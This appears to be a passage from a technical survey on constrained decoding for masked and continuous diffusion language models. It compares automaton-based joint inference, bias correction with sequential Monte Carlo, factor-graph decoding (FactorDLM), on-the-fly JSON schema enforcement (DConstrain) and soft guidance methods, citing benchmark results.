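DINGO accepts a block if its last state can still lead to a valid output, even if it isn't an accepting state. Suppose the point has a probability of 0.3 at both positions of the decimal example. The combination "11" then has probability 0.49, and DINGO returns it because a later token could still add the point. This is right for an early block, but in the last block an engineer should allow only accepting states. An earlier block can also leave too few tokens to reach an accepting state. To prevent this, the engineer can calculate in advance how many tokens each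 state needs to reach one, and exclude states that need more than the output has left.

Valid outputs can be shorter than the row if the automaton allows padding. Su and Zhang's automaton, for example, accepts end-of-text tokens after a finished record.

The automaton must also match the rule the operator wants to enforce. In *Twist, Don't Tilt*, Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026) reimplemented DINGO and Dang and Ermon's sampler and tested them on 94 of 100 JSON schemas, leaving out six that a standard library could not turn into regular expressions. Every output parsed as JSON, but only 98% or 99% matched the schema, depending on the model. Since the decoders guarantee that the automaton accepts the output, the one or two failures per model probably came from differences between the schema and its regular expression. A separate schema check on the finished text would catch such failures.

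### Automata with several paths for one string

In a nondeterministic automaton, a token can lead from one state to several, and the automaton accepts a string if at least one path ends in an accepting state. Such an automaton can be far smaller than a deterministic one for the same rule. For database queries, Dang and Ermon used nondeterministic automata with a median of 8,796 states because the deterministic versions would have been exponentially larger.

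With a nondeterministic automaton, the sampler still produces only valid strings, but it weights each string by its number of accepting paths. Suppose a reply must mention the word "refund" at least once. A simple nondeterministic automaton for this rule has two states. When it reads "refund" in the first state, it can either move to the accepting state or stay in the first. A reply that mentions the word three times therefore has three accepting paths, one for each mention. The sampler triples that reply's weight, so it favours replies that repeat the word.

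A deterministic automaton for this rule also needs only two states and has no such bias. When the deterministic version would be too large, the engineer must either accept the bias or use a search that takes maxima instead of sums. Every path for a string has the same probability, so the number of paths does not affect the maximum.

### Why exact steps do not give exact outputs

Ideally, a constrained decoder would produce valid outputs in the same proportions as the unconstrained model. Running the model repeatedly without constraints and discarding the invalid outputs would give this distribution. Dang and Ermon call direct sampling from this distribution intractable, and make each step exact instead.

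Thimmaiah and colleagues prove that a series of exact steps generally gives a different distribution. Their example has three tokens, each an "a" or a "b", and the rule requires any number of "a"s followed by at least one "b". The last token is already "b". The decoder fills position 2 in one step and position 1 in the next. The network initially gives each letter a probability of one half at each blank.

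If position 2 is "b", either letter can go at position 1. If position 2 is "a", position 1 must also be "a", which has probability 0.5 under the current predictions. The exact step therefore gives "a" half the weight of "b" at position 2 and chooses it one time in three.

Suppose that once "a" is in place at position 2, the network raises the probability of "a" at position 1 to 0.9. Without constraints, the model would write "aab" with probability $0.5\times0.9=0.45$ and "b" at position 2 with probability 0.5. Among valid outputs, "aab" should appear $0.45/0.95=9/19$ of the time, or 47%. The stepwise decoder writes it only 33% of the time, because it estimated the chance of a valid ending before the network updated its prediction for position 1. The next step can't correct this because the decoder has already fixed position 2.

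In general, let $x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T$ be the rows that the decoder passes through in $T$ steps. Let $Z(x';x)$ be the probability that filling the blanks of row $x'$ independently, using the predictions for row $x$, gives a valid output. Compared with the ideal distribution, the stepwise decoder changes the probability of this sequence of rows by a factor proportional to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{Z(x_t;x_{t-1})}{Z(x_t;x_t)}.$$

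Each fraction is the old estimate of the chance of a valid ending divided by the new one. For "aab" it is $0.5/0.9$. The bias disappears only if the product is the same for every valid sequence of rows. This happens when there is no constraint, or when the decoder fills everything in one step. But filling everything in one step ignores all the dependence the network could have learned from earlier tokens, so avoiding the bias this way would usually make the text worse.

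Left-to-right masks cause a cruder form of the same bias because they do not account for how probable a valid ending is, whereas the stepwise decoder does so using predictions that are one step out of date.

### How far the distribution moves

Su and Zhang measured how much the distribution shifts over several steps. Their decoder stores rules as tables instead of an automaton, but it also samples exactly at each step. They used 32 Countdown problems, each with 96 possible expressions, so they could calculate the constrained distribution at the first step exactly. For each problem, they drew 256 outputs by running all the steps and compared them with the first-step distribution.

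The total variation distance between the two distributions was 0.54 for Dream and 0.63 for LLaDA, on a scale from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions with no outcome in common. With only 256 draws, chance alone produces some distance. Drawing 256 outputs directly from the first distribution gave distances of 0.13 and 0.22, so the excess over chance was about 0.41 for both models.

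Dream's outputs shifted towards expressions that had looked less probable at the first step, while LLaDA's shifted towards more probable ones.

These distances do not measure the bias that Thimmaiah and colleagues describe. Even a decoder that matched the ideal distribution would move away from the first step's predictions, because the network revises them as tokens are filled in. The experiment does show that these revisions are large, which is when stepwise decoding can become biased.

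Thimmaiah and colleagues compared constrained outputs with the ideal distribution. For each model and number of steps, they generated 40,000 outputs without constraints and kept the valid ones as a reference. They compared these with 10,000 constrained outputs. The constraints were simple patterns, such as one that fixes which group of common tokens the first token must come from. They did not run this comparison on JSON schemas, so the size of the bias in tool calls is still unknown.

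### Correcting the bias with several copies

TWISTER, the decoder that Thimmaiah and colleagues propose, reduces the bias by running several copies of the output side by side. It uses twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a method that gives each copy a weight and updates it at every step, based on how likely the copy is to end well. One step works as follows:

1. Each copy draws a valid proposal with Dang and Ermon's sampler and commits some of the tokens.
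2. The network runs on each new row, as it would have to do for the next step anyway.
3. The decoder multiplies each copy's weight by $Z(x_t;x_t)/Z(x_t;x_{t-1})$, the new estimate of a valid ending divided by the old one.
4. If a few copies hold most of the weight, the decoder redraws the whole set in proportion to the weights. This duplicates heavy copies and drops light ones.

In the three-token example, reweighting multiplies the weight of copies with "a" at position 2 by $0.9/0.5=9/5$ and leaves the weight of copies with "b" unchanged. Their shares change from 1/3 and 2/3 to 9/19 and 10/19, which is the ideal distribution.

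Both estimates come from calculations the sampler already makes, so the correction needs no extra model, but the network must be run for every copy. With a limited number of copies the correction is approximate, and with one copy it has no effect because there is no other weight to compare.

In the JSON test, sampling with four copies took 1.8 to 2.0 times as long as Dang and Ermon's sampler, though Thimmaiah and colleagues had not optimised the code. The outputs matched their schemas about as often as before. The test did not check whether the values were correct, so it gives no evidence that removing the bias improves the answers.

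The proof assumes that the decoder chooses positions by the same rule with and without the constraint, and the bias test filled positions in random order. Neither directly covers a decoder that ranks positions by recomputed confidence, the method that gave Dang and Ermon their best results on Python calls.

Operators who need unbiased samples can also run the model without constraints and discard the invalid outputs. LLaDA-8B's sampled JSON calls were valid 84.7% of the time, so each valid output takes 1.2 runs on average, fewer than four copies would need. Dream's Python calls were valid only 4.4% of the time, so each valid output takes about 23 runs. These averages assume that every prompt has the same chance of success. A prompt for which the model almost never writes a valid output could take thousands of runs.

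## Enforcing constraints that are too large for one automaton

Joint inference with a finite automaton works only if the automaton is reasonably small. Some rules that take one sentence to describe need an automaton with millions of states. Two decoders from 2026 avoid building it. FactorDLM, by Su and Zhang, stores the rule as links between positions, while DConstrain, by Cao and colleagues, computes the states it needs during decoding.

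### Why the number of states explodes

An automaton's current state is its only record of the text so far, so two beginnings that need different endings must lead to different states. Checking that $k$ multiple-choice answers are repeated exactly therefore takes at least $4^k$ states. Su and Zhang's proof also covers nondeterministic automata. It picks one accepting path for each valid output $ww$. If the paths for two different answer sequences $w$ and $v$ shared a state after the first half, the automaton could switch from one path to the other there and accept the invalid output $wv$. Ten questions take at least 1,048,576 states, and 32 take more than $10^{19}$.

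The number of states depends on how many pairs of equal fields are open at once, meaning that one field comes before a given point in the text and the other after it. If $r$ pairs are open at some point and each has $q$ possible values, the automaton needs at least $q^r$ states. An engineer who controls the output format can sometimes avoid this by putting each repeat directly after its answer, so that only one pair is open at a time and the state has to record only one answer.

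A context-free grammar does not help when answers are repeated in the same order, because its size also grows exponentially with $k$. It would help if they were repeated in reverse order, because the pairs would then nest like brackets. Su and Zhang tried the same-order case with the grammar engine of Mündler and colleagues by listing every valid output for ten answers. The grammar was 44 MB and took 4.8 seconds to compile, and checking a single text took another 8.2 seconds.

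Allowing JSON keys in any order causes a similar problem, because the state has to record which keys have already appeared. For $k$ required keys, Cao and colleagues show that a deterministic automaton needs at least $2^k$ states and that a context-free grammar also grows exponentially.

Nesting also adds states. By the formula given earlier, three kinds of bracket with a maximum depth of eight need 9,842 states. A nested JSON object can have both problems, because the state has to record which objects are open and which keys each one already has, and the possibilities for each object multiply.

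Counting rules, by contrast, suit an automaton better than a table. An automaton can check that 256 bits have an even sum with only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A table marking which combinations are allowed would need an entry for each of the $2^{256}$ bit strings. It can't be split into smaller tables on the bits alone, because any 255 of the bits can take any values.

A rule that $n$ values must all differ needs either a large automaton or many direct links between positions. The automaton has to track which values have appeared, which takes $2^n$ states if there are $n$ values to choose from, and the direct links have to connect every pair of positions.

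### Storing a rule as links between positions

FactorDLM represents a constraint as a factor graph, a set of positions linked by small tables. Each table lists the allowed combinations for the positions it links. For the repeated answers, this takes $k$ tables of 16 entries each, one per pair.

The decoder finds the most probable valid output by variable elimination. It removes positions one at a time, and before removing each one, it records the best value there for every combination of values at the linked positions.

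For example, suppose a model assigns talks A, B and C to rooms 1, 2 and 3. Talk B overlaps in time with both of the others, so it can't share a room with either. A and C do not overlap, so they can share. The network gives these probabilities:

| Talk | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Taking the most probable room for each talk puts A and B in room 1 together. Variable elimination first removes A and C by finding the best room for each of them, given B's room. It then compares the three options for B:

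| B's room | Best room for A | Best room for C | Probability of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (0.3) | 2 (0.7) | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105 |
| 2 | 1 (0.6) | 1 (0.2) | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048 |
| 3 | 1 (0.6) | 2 (0.7) | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042 |

The most probable valid plan puts B in room 1 and the other two talks in room 2. A decoder that tested its most confident choices first would put C in room 2 and A in room 1, which would leave only room 3 for B. That plan is also valid, but less than half as probable.

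As with an automaton, replacing the maximum with a sum lets the decoder sample a valid output with the right probability. FactorDLM repeats the calculation at each denoising step and then commits the positions with the highest confidence in the result.

### Width and refusal

The amount of computation depends on the largest table that the elimination has to build, and the order of removal affects how large that table is. In the example, removing A first needs a nine-entry table for A and B, while removing B first would have needed a 27-entry table for all three talks. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so FactorDLM uses a rule of thumb.

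The induced width $w$ of an order is one less than the number of positions in the largest table. If each position has $d$ possible values, that table has up to

$$d^{\,w+1}$$

entries. The cost grows exponentially with the width but not with the length of the output. A row of 1,000 talks in which each overlaps only with the next still needs tables of only nine entries.

The earlier chessboard task is a bad case for this method. Each blank row is a position, and its value is the queen's column. Any two queens could share a column or a diagonal, so every pair of rows is linked. With eight blank rows on a 10×10 board, the largest table has $10^8$ entries, and with nine it has $10^9$.

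FactorDLM calculates the table sizes before it allocates any memory and rejects the task if they exceed a set limit, as it did with 110 of the 1,483 boards. An operator can handle such a rejection more easily than a system that runs out of memory halfway through a request. The decoder could still enforce the rule by committing one token at a time and using a constraint solver to check whether a valid completion remains, but this would bring back the bias of decoders that check tokens one at a time.

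Another option is to list all the valid outputs. Su and Zhang did this for trip planning, where the model orders a list of cities subject to flights and dates. Each city appears once, so the choice at each position depends on all the others. With seven cities, the tables exceeded the limit of about a million entries. But the flights and dates left few valid trips (a median of five per problem and at most 108), so the decoder could calculate the probability of each.

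### Results with FactorDLM

Su and Zhang tested nine tasks whose constraints link different positions, including graph colouring, Sudoku, meeting schedules and JSON records. When the decoder chose each position independently, between 0% and 79% of the outputs were valid, depending on the task and model. Dream-7B's meeting schedules had the highest rate. In graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours, only 2.7% of Dream's outputs and 0.9% of LLaDA-8B's were valid.

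Every output from FactorDLM was valid, though this doesn't count the 110 refused boards. The method guarantees valid outputs, so the test mainly confirms that the code works.

Enforcing the links added 0.41% to 6.86% to the running time. This range excludes the time to list the valid trips. It also excludes the JSON task with the largest tables, which Su and Zhang did not time. They ran the models on a single graphics card, and the network took over 98.6% of the running time in one profile. With faster serving software, enforcing the links would take up a larger share.

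An engineer could also give the rule and the network's probabilities to a general-purpose solver at each step. Su and Zhang compared FactorDLM with CP-SAT, a widely used solver, on eight test problems that both solved exactly. FactorDLM was 13.6 times faster on average, partly because it prepares the links once and reuses them when the probabilities change.

### Combining a schema with links

Many outputs have to follow a schema and also respect links between fields. FactorDLM can combine the two because an automaton is a chain-shaped factor graph. The decoder adds a variable for the automaton's state between each pair of neighbouring tokens, along with a table of the allowed transitions. Variable elimination then handles the schema and the links together.

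The JSON records described earlier show why both parts are necessary. With the schema automaton alone, 64–73% of these variable-length records had a broken reference. With fixed-length records, decoding with only the links made every reference correct, but none of the records was well-formed JSON. Using both parts made every record valid, for fixed-length and variable-length records alike.

These records do not need a factor graph, though. Su and Zhang calculate that one automaton for the schema and the references would need 3,021 states for the fixed-length records and at least 23,409 for the others, which they consider practical. FactorDLM's largest table for the longer records had 7.6 million entries. The factor graph is more convenient here because the engineer can write the schema and the links separately. For the repeated answers, however, a single automaton soon becomes impossible.

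Free text needs one more step, because a table over a whole vocabulary would be huge. If the rule treats a group of tokens alike, the decoder can handle the group as a single value and pick the token afterwards. For a text field in JSON, this group includes 146,922 of Dream's 152,064 tokens and leaves out those with quotation marks, backslashes or control characters. The tests covered only text fields of one to three tokens, so they give no evidence about longer ones.

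### Working out the states during decoding

DConstrain handles nested objects and keys that can appear in any order. At each point in a JSON text, the decoder must track its place in the schema, which objects are still open, and which keys each object already has. A finite automaton needs a separate state for every combination of these. DConstrain precomputes only the place in the schema.

For each place in the schema and each token, it compiles a short program that describes the token's effect. At run time, the decoder gives this program the list of open objects and the set of written keys. For example, the program for the token "}}" from earlier closes the inner object, looks up the parent in the list, checks that the parent has all its required keys and then closes it. The same program works for any parent and any set of keys. For an object with ten keys, the set is represented by ten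 bits, and one program replaces separate entries for all 1,024 possible sets.

To decode a block, DConstrain starts from the situation at the block's left edge and runs the programs for the tokens that could come next. It then does the same from each resulting situation, position by position. This produces a graph of all the valid ways to fill the block, which the decoder can use, as it would an automaton, to find the most probable output or draw a random one. The graph doesn't depend on the network's predictions, so the processor can build it while the graphics card runs the network.

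DConstrain also groups tokens that have the same effect, such as most words inside a text value. Without this grouping, the joint choice took 6.8 times as long in a test with LLaDA2.2's vocabulary. When Cao and colleagues instead built the sets of written keys into the compiled programs, compilation took 14.6 times as long.

The many combinations can still appear at run time, because the decoder has to track every set of keys that is possible in the block. If a block has room for five of ten optional keys, the decoder may have to track 252 different sets of five by the end of the block. Short blocks and tokens already in place reduce this number. In the tests on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, constraints increased DiffusionGemma's time per token by 26.6% when the keys had a fixed order and by 61.7% when they could come in any order. For LLaDA2.2, the increases were 71.8% and 90.4%.

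### Which schemas it can handle

Cao and colleagues compared DConstrain with their optimised version of DINGO. The table shows the percentage of schemas that each method could prepare within 180 seconds, with nesting limited to four levels. The first figure in each cell is for LLaDA2.2's vocabulary and the second for DiffusionGemma's.

| Schemas | Key order | Optimised DINGO | DConstrain |
|---|---|---|---|
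| Berkeley function calls | Fixed | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Berkeley function calls | Any | 71.3 / 85.8 | 100 / 100 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Fixed | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Any | 9.9 / 13.7 | 100 / 100 |
| JSONSchemaBench | Fixed | 74.8 / 77.6 | 81.4 / 83.3 |

ComplexFuncBench is another set of function calls, and JSONSchemaBench contains varied and often complex schemas. With a fixed order, the automaton was small enough for all the function calls, but allowing any order made it too large for most of ComplexFuncBench.

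With LLaDA2.2's vocabulary, DConstrain failed on almost one in five schemas in JSONSchemaBench. 13.7% of the schemas used features DConstrain does not support, such as a rule that exactly one of several alternatives must apply, and another 4.8% exceeded its time or memory limits. So engineers should test the schemas they plan to use before relying on it.

Even when the optimised DINGO could prepare a schema that allows keys in any order, it generated output more slowly than DConstrain. On the cases both decoders finished, it took 6.7 times as long with LLaDA2.2 and 46 times as long with DiffusionGemma.

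### How a fixed key order can halve accuracy

With DConstrain, DiffusionGemma's accuracy on the Berkeley function calls was 81.56% when keys could appear in any order but only 37.27% when the order was fixed. Accuracy without any constraint was about 76%, so the fixed order roughly halved the number of correct calls, even though it made every call valid.

This drop most likely comes from the rule that all four decoders enforced, not from the choice of decoder. The decoders choose tokens in quite different ways, yet with the same fixed order, the optimised DINGO got 37.19% right, LAVE 36.71% and EPIC 36.63%.

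LLaDA2.2 lost much less, dropping from 80.80% without a constraint to 72.71% with DConstrain and a fixed key order. An engineer who fixes the key order to keep an automaton small should therefore measure accuracy with and without the constraint, because a test that only checks whether the output matches the schema would not reveal the drop.

### Valid records that ignore the request

FactorDLM's results on the fixed-length JSON records show an even larger gap between validity and correctness. Each of 500 requests asked for two users with specified names and roles, and an action that refers to them. The rules allowed 2,160 records, but only two matched each request, one for each order of the users.

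In the simplest test, the decoder ran the network once on a blank row and took the most probable valid record. All 500 records from each model were valid. LLaDA-8B's records matched the request 41.4% of the time, but Dream-7B's never did.

Su and Zhang then had the decoder list the eight most probable valid records and used the model to choose among them. To score a record, they blanked out each token in turn, ran the network and added up the log-probabilities of the missing tokens. The table shows the percentage of requests that had a correct result.

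| Method | Dream-7B | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema automaton only | 0.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Schema and links, most probable record | 0.0 | 41.4 | 43.4 |
| Schema and links, best-scoring of eight | 0.0 | 92.0 | 96.4 |
| Correct record among the eight | 0.0 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

Picking a valid record at random would match the request 0.09% of the time, so the two LLaDA models clearly used the request. The second look more than doubled their scores, but it took 584 extra runs of the network per request, one for each of the 73 tokens in each of eight records.

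None of Dream's eight records was ever correct, so choosing among them differently could not have helped. Part of the problem may be that the decoder chose everything from predictions made while the row was blank. On a similar task with a short free-text note, Dream also produced no correct records in a single pass. When the decoder filled the fixed fields over several steps and then the note, 20.0% of Dream's records were correct.

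Enforcing a rule can also hide how little the model contributes. In the meeting task, the model had to schedule meetings with as many people as possible, but skipping someone was always allowed. With FactorDLM, Dream's schedules reached 55.8% of the best possible score on average. Replacing its predictions with random numbers gave 62.6%. LLaDA-8B reached 83.5%, but shuffling its predictions between people raised this to 86.6%. The scores mostly reflected how often the decoder skipped a meeting. Comparing the model with random predictions is therefore a useful check when the constraint leaves only a few valid outputs.

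### Guidance without a guarantee

Some rules have no automaton, grammar or set of links that a decoder could use. For example, an operator may want to limit a toxicity score that a separate classifier computes from the whole text. Soft guidance changes the network's probabilities to make violations of such a rule less likely, but it does not rule them out.

*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* describes a method that adjusts the predictions after each denoising step. It searches for distributions close to the network's own whose most probable text satisfies the rule. If $x'$ stands for the network's predictions, $y$ for the adjusted ones and $V(y)$ for the amount by which the text breaks the rule, the search tries to minimise

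$$D(x'\,\|\,y)+\lambda V(y)+\frac{\mu}{2}V(y)^2.$$

The first term keeps the adjusted predictions close to the original. The other two penalise violations, and the method increases $\lambda$ and $\mu$ while the rule remains broken. The method follows the gradient of this expression, which shows how small changes in the probabilities affect its value. Picking the most probable token has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation instead during the search.

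The method had no violations in its own tests on toxicity, molecules and instructions, but its theoretical guarantee covers only convex sets, in which any mixture of two allowed points is also allowed. Joint rules on text usually don't have this property. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid, but averaging them gives the digit and the point a probability of one half each at both positions. Sampling each position independently can then produce "..", which is invalid.

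A cheaper method comes from *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion*. It handles rules about a total, such as "at least ten words about the sea". Each token $v$ contributes an amount $b(v)$ to the total, which here is one for a sea word and zero for any other. The decoder multiplies the token's probability by

$$e^{\lambda b(v)}$$

and rescales. It raises $\lambda$ when the text falls behind the target and lowers it when the text is ahead. In a story of 256 tokens, for instance, the text should have five sea words by the halfway point. If it has only two, $\lambda$ goes up and sea words become more likely in the remaining positions.

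The method is designed to meet the target on average, which is much weaker than meeting it in every output. Suppose a two-token output must have exactly one decimal point, and each position independently has a point with probability one half. The average number of points is one, but half of the outputs have none or two.

The paper also tested both methods. The stories needed at least ten sea-related words, and the molecules needed a minimum weight. The playlist figure is the percentage of songs in the requested genre, not of whole playlists.

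| Method | Stories (%) | Molecules (%) | Playlist songs (%) | Sampling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.5 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 1.00× |
| Fixed increase for wanted tokens | 81.9 | 41.4 | 1.7 | 1.03× |
| Constrained Discrete Diffusion | 38.0 | 42.2 | 9.2 | 7.28× |
| Primal-dual decoding | 92.1 | 48.5 | 9.3 | 1.03× |

The developers of primal-dual decoding ran these tests, and the tasks suit their method well. Still, Constrained Discrete Diffusion met the target in only 38% of the stories, so its earlier record of no violations does not hold on every task.

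The story rule did not need soft guidance. An automaton that counts sea words up to ten has eleven states, and joint inference with it would have made every story valid. It makes sense to look for an exact form of the rule before turning to guidance.

If every output must satisfy the rule, *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding* recommends adding a check at the end or discarding failed outputs. Guidance then saves time by reducing the number of attempts. With guidance, the success rate is 92.1%, so a valid story takes 1.1 attempts on average, compared with 200 without it.

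### Models that work with continuous values

Some diffusion language models, such as PLAID, gradually remove noise from a row of numbers and convert the result to text at the end. The methods for committing tokens do not apply to these models directly because they do not fill blanks with tokens.

*Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) introduces Diffinity, a method that steers PLAID toward text matching a regular expression, without extra training. At each step, Diffinity estimates the probability that the current numbers will turn into matching text, then shifts the numbers in the direction that raises it.

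*Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* reports that between 68% and 96% of outputs satisfied the rule in tests on 180 regular expressions for JSON and ordinary text. PLAID has its own guidance for single tokens, such as making a particular word more likely at a given position. On the simple rules that both methods can express, Diffinity succeeded 92.9% of the time and PLAID's own guidance succeeded 59.4% of the time. Diffinity's tables can take up more memory than the model when an automaton has more than three million transitions.

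A masked model can enforce the same regular expressions exactly if their automata are small enough. An operator who needs a guarantee therefore has a reason to choose a masked model over a continuous one.

### Choosing a method

The table applies when committed tokens stay in place and the encoded rule matches the one the operator wants. "Valid" means every finished output satisfies the rule.

| Constraint | Method | Guarantee | Main limit |
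|---|---|---|---|
| A separate list of allowed tokens for each position | Per-position masks | Valid for any batch size | The positions must be known in advance |
| Phrase bans, adjacency, counts or labels of several tokens | Joint inference with a finite automaton | Valid | Number of states |
| JSON with few keys or a fixed key order | Joint inference with a finite automaton | Valid | A fixed order can reduce accuracy |
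| Nested JSON with many keys in any order | DConstrain | Valid | Some schema features are unsupported |
| Fields that must match, differ or refer to each other | FactorDLM | Valid | Width of the graph |
| A schema with links between fields | FactorDLM with the schema automaton in the graph | Valid | Width, and short free-text fields in the tests so far |
| Many links but few valid outputs | List the valid outputs and choose by probability | Valid | The list must stay short |
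| Many links and many valid outputs | Fill one position at a time and check with a solver | Valid if every check finishes | Slow, with a biased choice |
| Program code and other deep nesting | Check tokens against a grammar before committing them | Valid if the check is exact and the output has enough room | Biased choice, and text from the fallback |
| A total that only has to hold on average | Primal-dual decoding | None for a single output | Needs a final check if the rule is strict |
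| A score from a classifier | Constrained Discrete Diffusion, or generate and check | None without a final check | Errors in the classifier |
| A regular expression on a continuous diffusion model | Diffinity | None without a final check | 4–32% of outputs failed in tests |
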